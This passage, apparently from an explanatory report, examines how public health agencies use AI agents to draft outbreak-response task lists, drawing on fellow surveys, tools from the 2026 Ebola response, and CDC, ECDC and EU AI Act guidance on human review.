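Among the 69 users, 91% used AI to find errors in code and 75% to write it. Fewer used it for tasks such as emails and note-taking (42%), background information (30%) and drafting abstracts or other documents (29%). The survey had no answer option for planning an outbreak response. In written comments, fellows mentioned using AI to organise project timelines, which was the closest reported use to drafting a task list.

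Nearly all the users (96%) were at least somewhat comfortable with AI, but that comfort came mainly from using it for coding. Faulty code often stops with an error message or produces an obviously strange result, whereas a task list that leaves out the search for other dengue patients has no such obvious sign of error. A fellow who has learned to trust AI with code may therefore trust it too much with a plan.

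| Programme (respondents) | Used AI at work | Had any AI training | Knew of an AI policy at their institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (36) | 89% | 14% | 22% |
| United States (56) | 54% | 23% | 63% |
| Canada (13) | 54% | 23% | 46% |

European fellows used AI the most and were the least likely to know of a policy on it. Their lower rate of training could be due to chance, but the gap in policy awareness between Europe and the US is too large to be explained by chance. Across all three programmes, only 33 of the 105 fellows knew of a policy and where to find it.

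Smith and colleagues also warn that supervisors may adopt AI more slowly than the fellows they supervise. This could weaken expert sign-off, because the person who approves a draft may know the disease well but not the software's typical mistakes. They suggest training supervisors to guide fellows. In August 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued the first draft of a guide for these programmes, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)*, which covers when trainees can use AI and what to teach them about it.

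The survey ran from 25 November to 5 December 2024, before researchers had published agents that draft task lists, and it covered only trainees in wealthy countries. It therefore can't show how many agencies use such agents now.

### Few published records of use

In a literature review from October 2026, Harrison and Evans screened 5,400 records published between January 2020 and July 2025 for accounts of AI tools that public health professionals had used in practice in settings relevant to high-income countries. Only eight reports qualified. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about summarising research evidence and one about forecasting demand for health services.

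Most of the eight did not evaluate effectiveness rigorously, and their results were mixed. Users of one chatbot found it helpful, while another was ineffective and risked damaging trust in the organisation that developed it.

Harrison and Evans excluded outbreaks, so their count doesn't apply directly to task lists. But if most of the fellows who answered the survey were using AI in 2024 and a search of four databases found eight reports, most everyday use probably never reaches a journal. Mistakes in that work would be just as hard to find, so a lack of published failures would be weak evidence that agencies' drafts are safe.

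### Uses of AI in the 2026 Ebola response

Journalists and aid organisations have written about the technology used during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so it is better documented. They describe several uses, only some of which involve a language model.

| Job | Example from the response | What staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A system that scans news, social media and some local radio | Early signs of unusual illness |
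| Case tracking | Shared laboratory results, and contact lists on phones and tablets | An up-to-date record of patients and contacts |
| Analysis | Maps of cases against areas of armed conflict | A picture of where staff may be in danger |
| Forecasting | An estimated 80% chance of spread to Uganda | A warning |
| Report writing | A situation report in an hour instead of a day | A draft document |
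| Recommendations | Suggested priorities for the response | Advice for planners |

The first two rows come from *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (ICT&health, 2026), an interview with Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for WHO in Africa. Forty-four of the 47 countries in WHO's African region use the detection system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). Koua credits this kind of work with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Faster detection lets the response start sooner, but someone still has to decide which office does what.

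Richard Hatchett, head of the vaccine-funding Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, described the conflict maps in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026). The maps matter because armed groups could put contact tracers at risk. They could show, for example, that a team needs an escort or that a local organisation should do the tracing, but a planner has to change the task list.

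The Uganda forecast comes from the WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response*. After the forecast, laboratory tests in Uganda confirmed two further cases, and the government postponed a large annual celebration to limit the spread. One correct forecast doesn't establish that the system is accurate, since an 80% estimate should be wrong one time in five. The foundation also raises money for WHO, so it has a reason to highlight successes.

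Writing situation reports is closer to what a task-list agent does. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a cut in writing time from a day to an hour, along with experts' warnings about opaque systems and unresolved risks. A situation report describes what has happened, so a reviewer can check it against case counts and field reports. A task list also contains instructions, which a reviewer has to check against the rules.

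### Recommendations shared with UNICEF

None of the accounts of the Ebola response found so far describes a task list drafted by a language model. The closest case, in the last row of the table, is the Latent Outbreak Visibility System (LOVS), which one person built and maintains. It collects public information from the many organisations in the response. On 12 June 2026, its developer used language models to analyse this information and produce recommendations, then shared them with UNICEF, the UN children's agency.

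UNICEF published an updated response plan at the end of July. According to Apolitical, a comparison found "substantial alignment" between this plan and LOVS's output, which had included most of the same priorities about six weeks earlier.

This overlap is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the recommendations were good and no evidence that UNICEF used them. LOVS draws on documents published by UNICEF, WHO and the Congolese health ministry, so planners who read the same documents could have reached the same priorities without seeing the recommendations. The published account gives no count of matching priorities or list of what the model missed or added. The comparison also has the same weakness as a completeness score, because a long set of recommendations will overlap with almost any plan.

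The developer's forecasts are easier to judge than its recommendations because they had fixed dates. On 22 June, LOVS predicted more than 1,965 confirmed cases and more than 988 confirmed deaths by 19 July. The official totals were 2,423 and 967, so the first forecast was right and the second was narrowly wrong. The recommendations could be tested similarly if the developer published each one with a date, a responsible organisation and a way to tell whether it had worked.

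LOVS also flagged breakdowns at points where two organisations have overlapping duties and neither is fully accountable for the handover, especially between contact tracing and patient care. A task list can hide this problem. For example, one organisation may follow up contacts while another runs the treatment centre. A list can assign both tasks correctly and still leave a contact with a fever waiting at home, because each organisation expects the other to arrange transport. A reviewer who checks entries one at a time would approve both. When one task depends on a patient, sample or report from another, the list should also state who is responsible for the handover and when it is due.

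Apolitical reports that people reviewed all of the system's code and statistical models, and says that human review of the system's analyses is also essential. There is no similar account of how anyone checked the June recommendations before UNICEF received them.

### European work on extracting outbreak facts

An agent needs accurate facts about an outbreak before it can draft a task list. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have been testing whether language models can extract such facts from unstructured text. *The Digital Health Perspectives*, which the centre published in July 2026, describes prototypes that turn material from EIOS into structured records and link them in a database. Other prototypes use retrieval to write accounts of health threats from WHO's outbreak reports.

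The researchers combined several language models because this gave more reliable results than using one. They still list invented content and slow adaptation to new knowledge among the models' limitations. Either could put a wrong fact about the outbreak into a task list, and a check against the stored rules would not catch it.

In August, the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) described exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The centre wants human oversight established before such tools are used in real surveillance. Both publications are about understanding an outbreak, so neither is evidence that a model can plan the response.

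### What official guidance asks of the reviewer

The most relevant US guidance is CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, an undated document for state, tribal, local and territorial health agencies. It covers "deep research" tools, agents that search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. EpiPlanAgent instead drafts from a stored file, but the reviewer's job is similar.

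CDC's main instruction is to "have a qualified reviewer verify sources, facts, and conclusions before use or release." CDC adds that a person should be accountable for the final product. The guidance does not define "qualified", set a minimum review time or explain how to check for anything the tool left out.

CDC recommends saving prompts and outputs so that others can reproduce the work. These records would help an agency find out later whether an error came from the software or from a person's edit. To show that someone had checked the draft, the agency would also need to keep the reviewer's answers, such as which version of the dengue protocol they used and whether they marked each required action as present, missing or not applicable.

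In *Annex 17. Do's and Don'ts*, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) requires fellows in its programme to always validate AI output and forbids them to rely solely on AI for decisions that affect public health. The second rule is loose, because an official who glances at a draft and signs it has technically not relied solely on AI.

ECDC generally prefers that a person write the first draft. A fellow may write a text in basic language and have AI improve it, or ask AI for feedback on a letter, but should not let AI write a manuscript independently. EpiPlanAgent works in the reverse order. Under ECDC's approach, an epidemiologist would write the task list and the software would look for gaps. ECDC also warns that AI doesn't identify factual mistakes in the text it reviews, so the epidemiologist would still have to check each deadline against the rules.

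### When the EU's AI Act would apply

ECDC bases its principle of human oversight on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which it sums up as keeping AI systems as "tools to support human decisions rather than replacing them". Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of what people use them for. The listed uses include dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients, but not planning an outbreak response. An agent that only drafted task lists would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, but one that also decided which patients an ambulance should reach first could fall within it.

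If an agent counted as high-risk, its developer would have to design it so that the people overseeing it could understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under a separate article, the agency would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time.

The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. As a general rule, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A health agency could adopt the same rule only for the few entries in a task list that could do the most harm, such as a quarantine order or a decision to end mosquito control.

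| Document | Main duty | Minimum review time | Reviewer's training | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's considerations | Verify sources, facts and conclusions before use | None, but CDC warns about tight timelines | "Qualified", without a definition | Saved prompts and outputs |
| ECDC's rules for fellows | Validate AI output; don't rely solely on AI for decisions | None | No set course | Disclosure that AI helped |
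| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | None | Necessary competence and training | Automatic logs of the system's operation |

None of these records would show how carefully a person had read the draft. Disclosure is useful for accountability, but it may not help the next reader find errors. In the experiments on doctors described earlier, wrong advice did about as much damage whether researchers attributed it to a person or to AI.

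ECDC's document also contains a small error. It cites Article 29 of the Act for the accountability of organisations that operate AI systems, but the adopted Act puts those duties in Article 26. Article 29 was the correct number in the Commission's 2021 proposal. A software agent with ECDC's document in its knowledge base would repeat the wrong number, and a reviewer who checked the draft only against that document would approve it.

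### Urgent tasks and patient data

One part of the guidance could make a task-list agent hard to use in practice. CDC lists a timeline too tight for verification and expert review as a problem, along with vague prompts and data that the tool can't reach. Outbreak planning often has such a timeline. Under China's dengue protocol, for example, a county CDC has two hours to report a cluster of cases.

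An agency could meet the deadline and still review the draft by deciding in advance which tasks always start at once, such as reporting a cluster, and having staff do them under standing orders. The agent would draft the rest of the list in the meantime, and the reviewer would have longer to check it.

The second difficulty is privacy. CDC also considers it a problem when an agency can't safely expose personal and health information to an outside tool. It allows non-public data only in systems that the agency has approved, with explicit authorisation and a security and privacy review. ECDC tells fellows never to enter personal or confidential data into AI tools. A dengue case report contains a lot of such data, which in the Shanghai example included where the student lived, worked and had been.

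Removing all of that would ruin the draft, because the agent can't list mosquito control around a workplace that is missing from its input. An agency could instead replace each address with a label, such as "dormitory" or "workplace 1", and have ordinary software restore the addresses afterwards. The draft could then still include both sites for treatment. But dates and unusual circumstances can identify a patient even without a name, so an approved system inside the agency would be safer.

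CDC's guidance is less clear on legal questions. It lists legal decisions among the tasks that need professional judgment, yet one of its sample prompts has the tool "decide whether it is impermissible for CDC to agree to certain terms". The note beside the prompt describes the narrower purpose of finding points for lawyers to review. Task lists raise the same issue because who is responsible for a task is partly a legal question. Prompting the agent to quote the rule that assigns a duty to an office would leave the decision to a person and make it easier to check.

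### Whether to use the tools now or set standards first

People who want to use AI in outbreaks now argue that waiting does harm. allAfrica's *From Data to Decisions* describes African countries that face several epidemics, climate hazards and humanitarian crises at once, often with uneven capacity to analyse information. When warnings from laboratories, communities and weather services stay in separate places, there is less time to act on them. Akwagyiram argues that AI could also soften the effect of deep cuts in Western aid, but warns that an invented fact could do outsized harm in an emergency. Akwagyiram sees hope in the technology but says it is still in its infancy, and quotes Hatchett as admitting that "we're kind of learning in real time".

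Smith and colleagues similarly want training programmes to teach fellows to use AI, with clear rules and protection for the skills that fellows need to develop themselves. Varma, the emergency physician quoted at the start, also favours using the tools as long as a skilled person reviews every text.

Others want evidence before agencies depend on new tools. Harrison and Evans argue that public health teams should evaluate new AI interventions for effectiveness and cost, and publish the results so that other teams can use them. In its July report, the Joint Research Centre calls for a "problem-first, technology-second" approach. In April, *WHO Regional Office for the Eastern Mediterranean launches AI Community of Practice* (2026) announced a group that will develop practical guidance on several uses of AI, including operational response.

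The case for early use is strongest where few people are available to write a plan, but those places also have the fewest people who can check one. An experienced epidemiologist in a well-staffed city can correct a poor draft but may save only a little time with a good one. A junior officer working alone in a remote district could benefit far more, but is also more likely to send out a list with a serious gap. An agency that adopts the software because of aid cuts may have lost the reviewers who make it safe to use.

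Waiting for complete standards also has a drawback, because people who write plans by hand leave out required actions too. A cautious agency could start by running the software alongside its usual method during real outbreaks. Staff would write and follow their own list, and a second team would compare it with the agent's draft after the first urgent tasks were under way. If the draft included something important that staff had missed, they could check it against the rules and add it. If the draft was wrong, nobody would have acted on it, and the agency would have a record of an error that its reviewers need to be able to catch.
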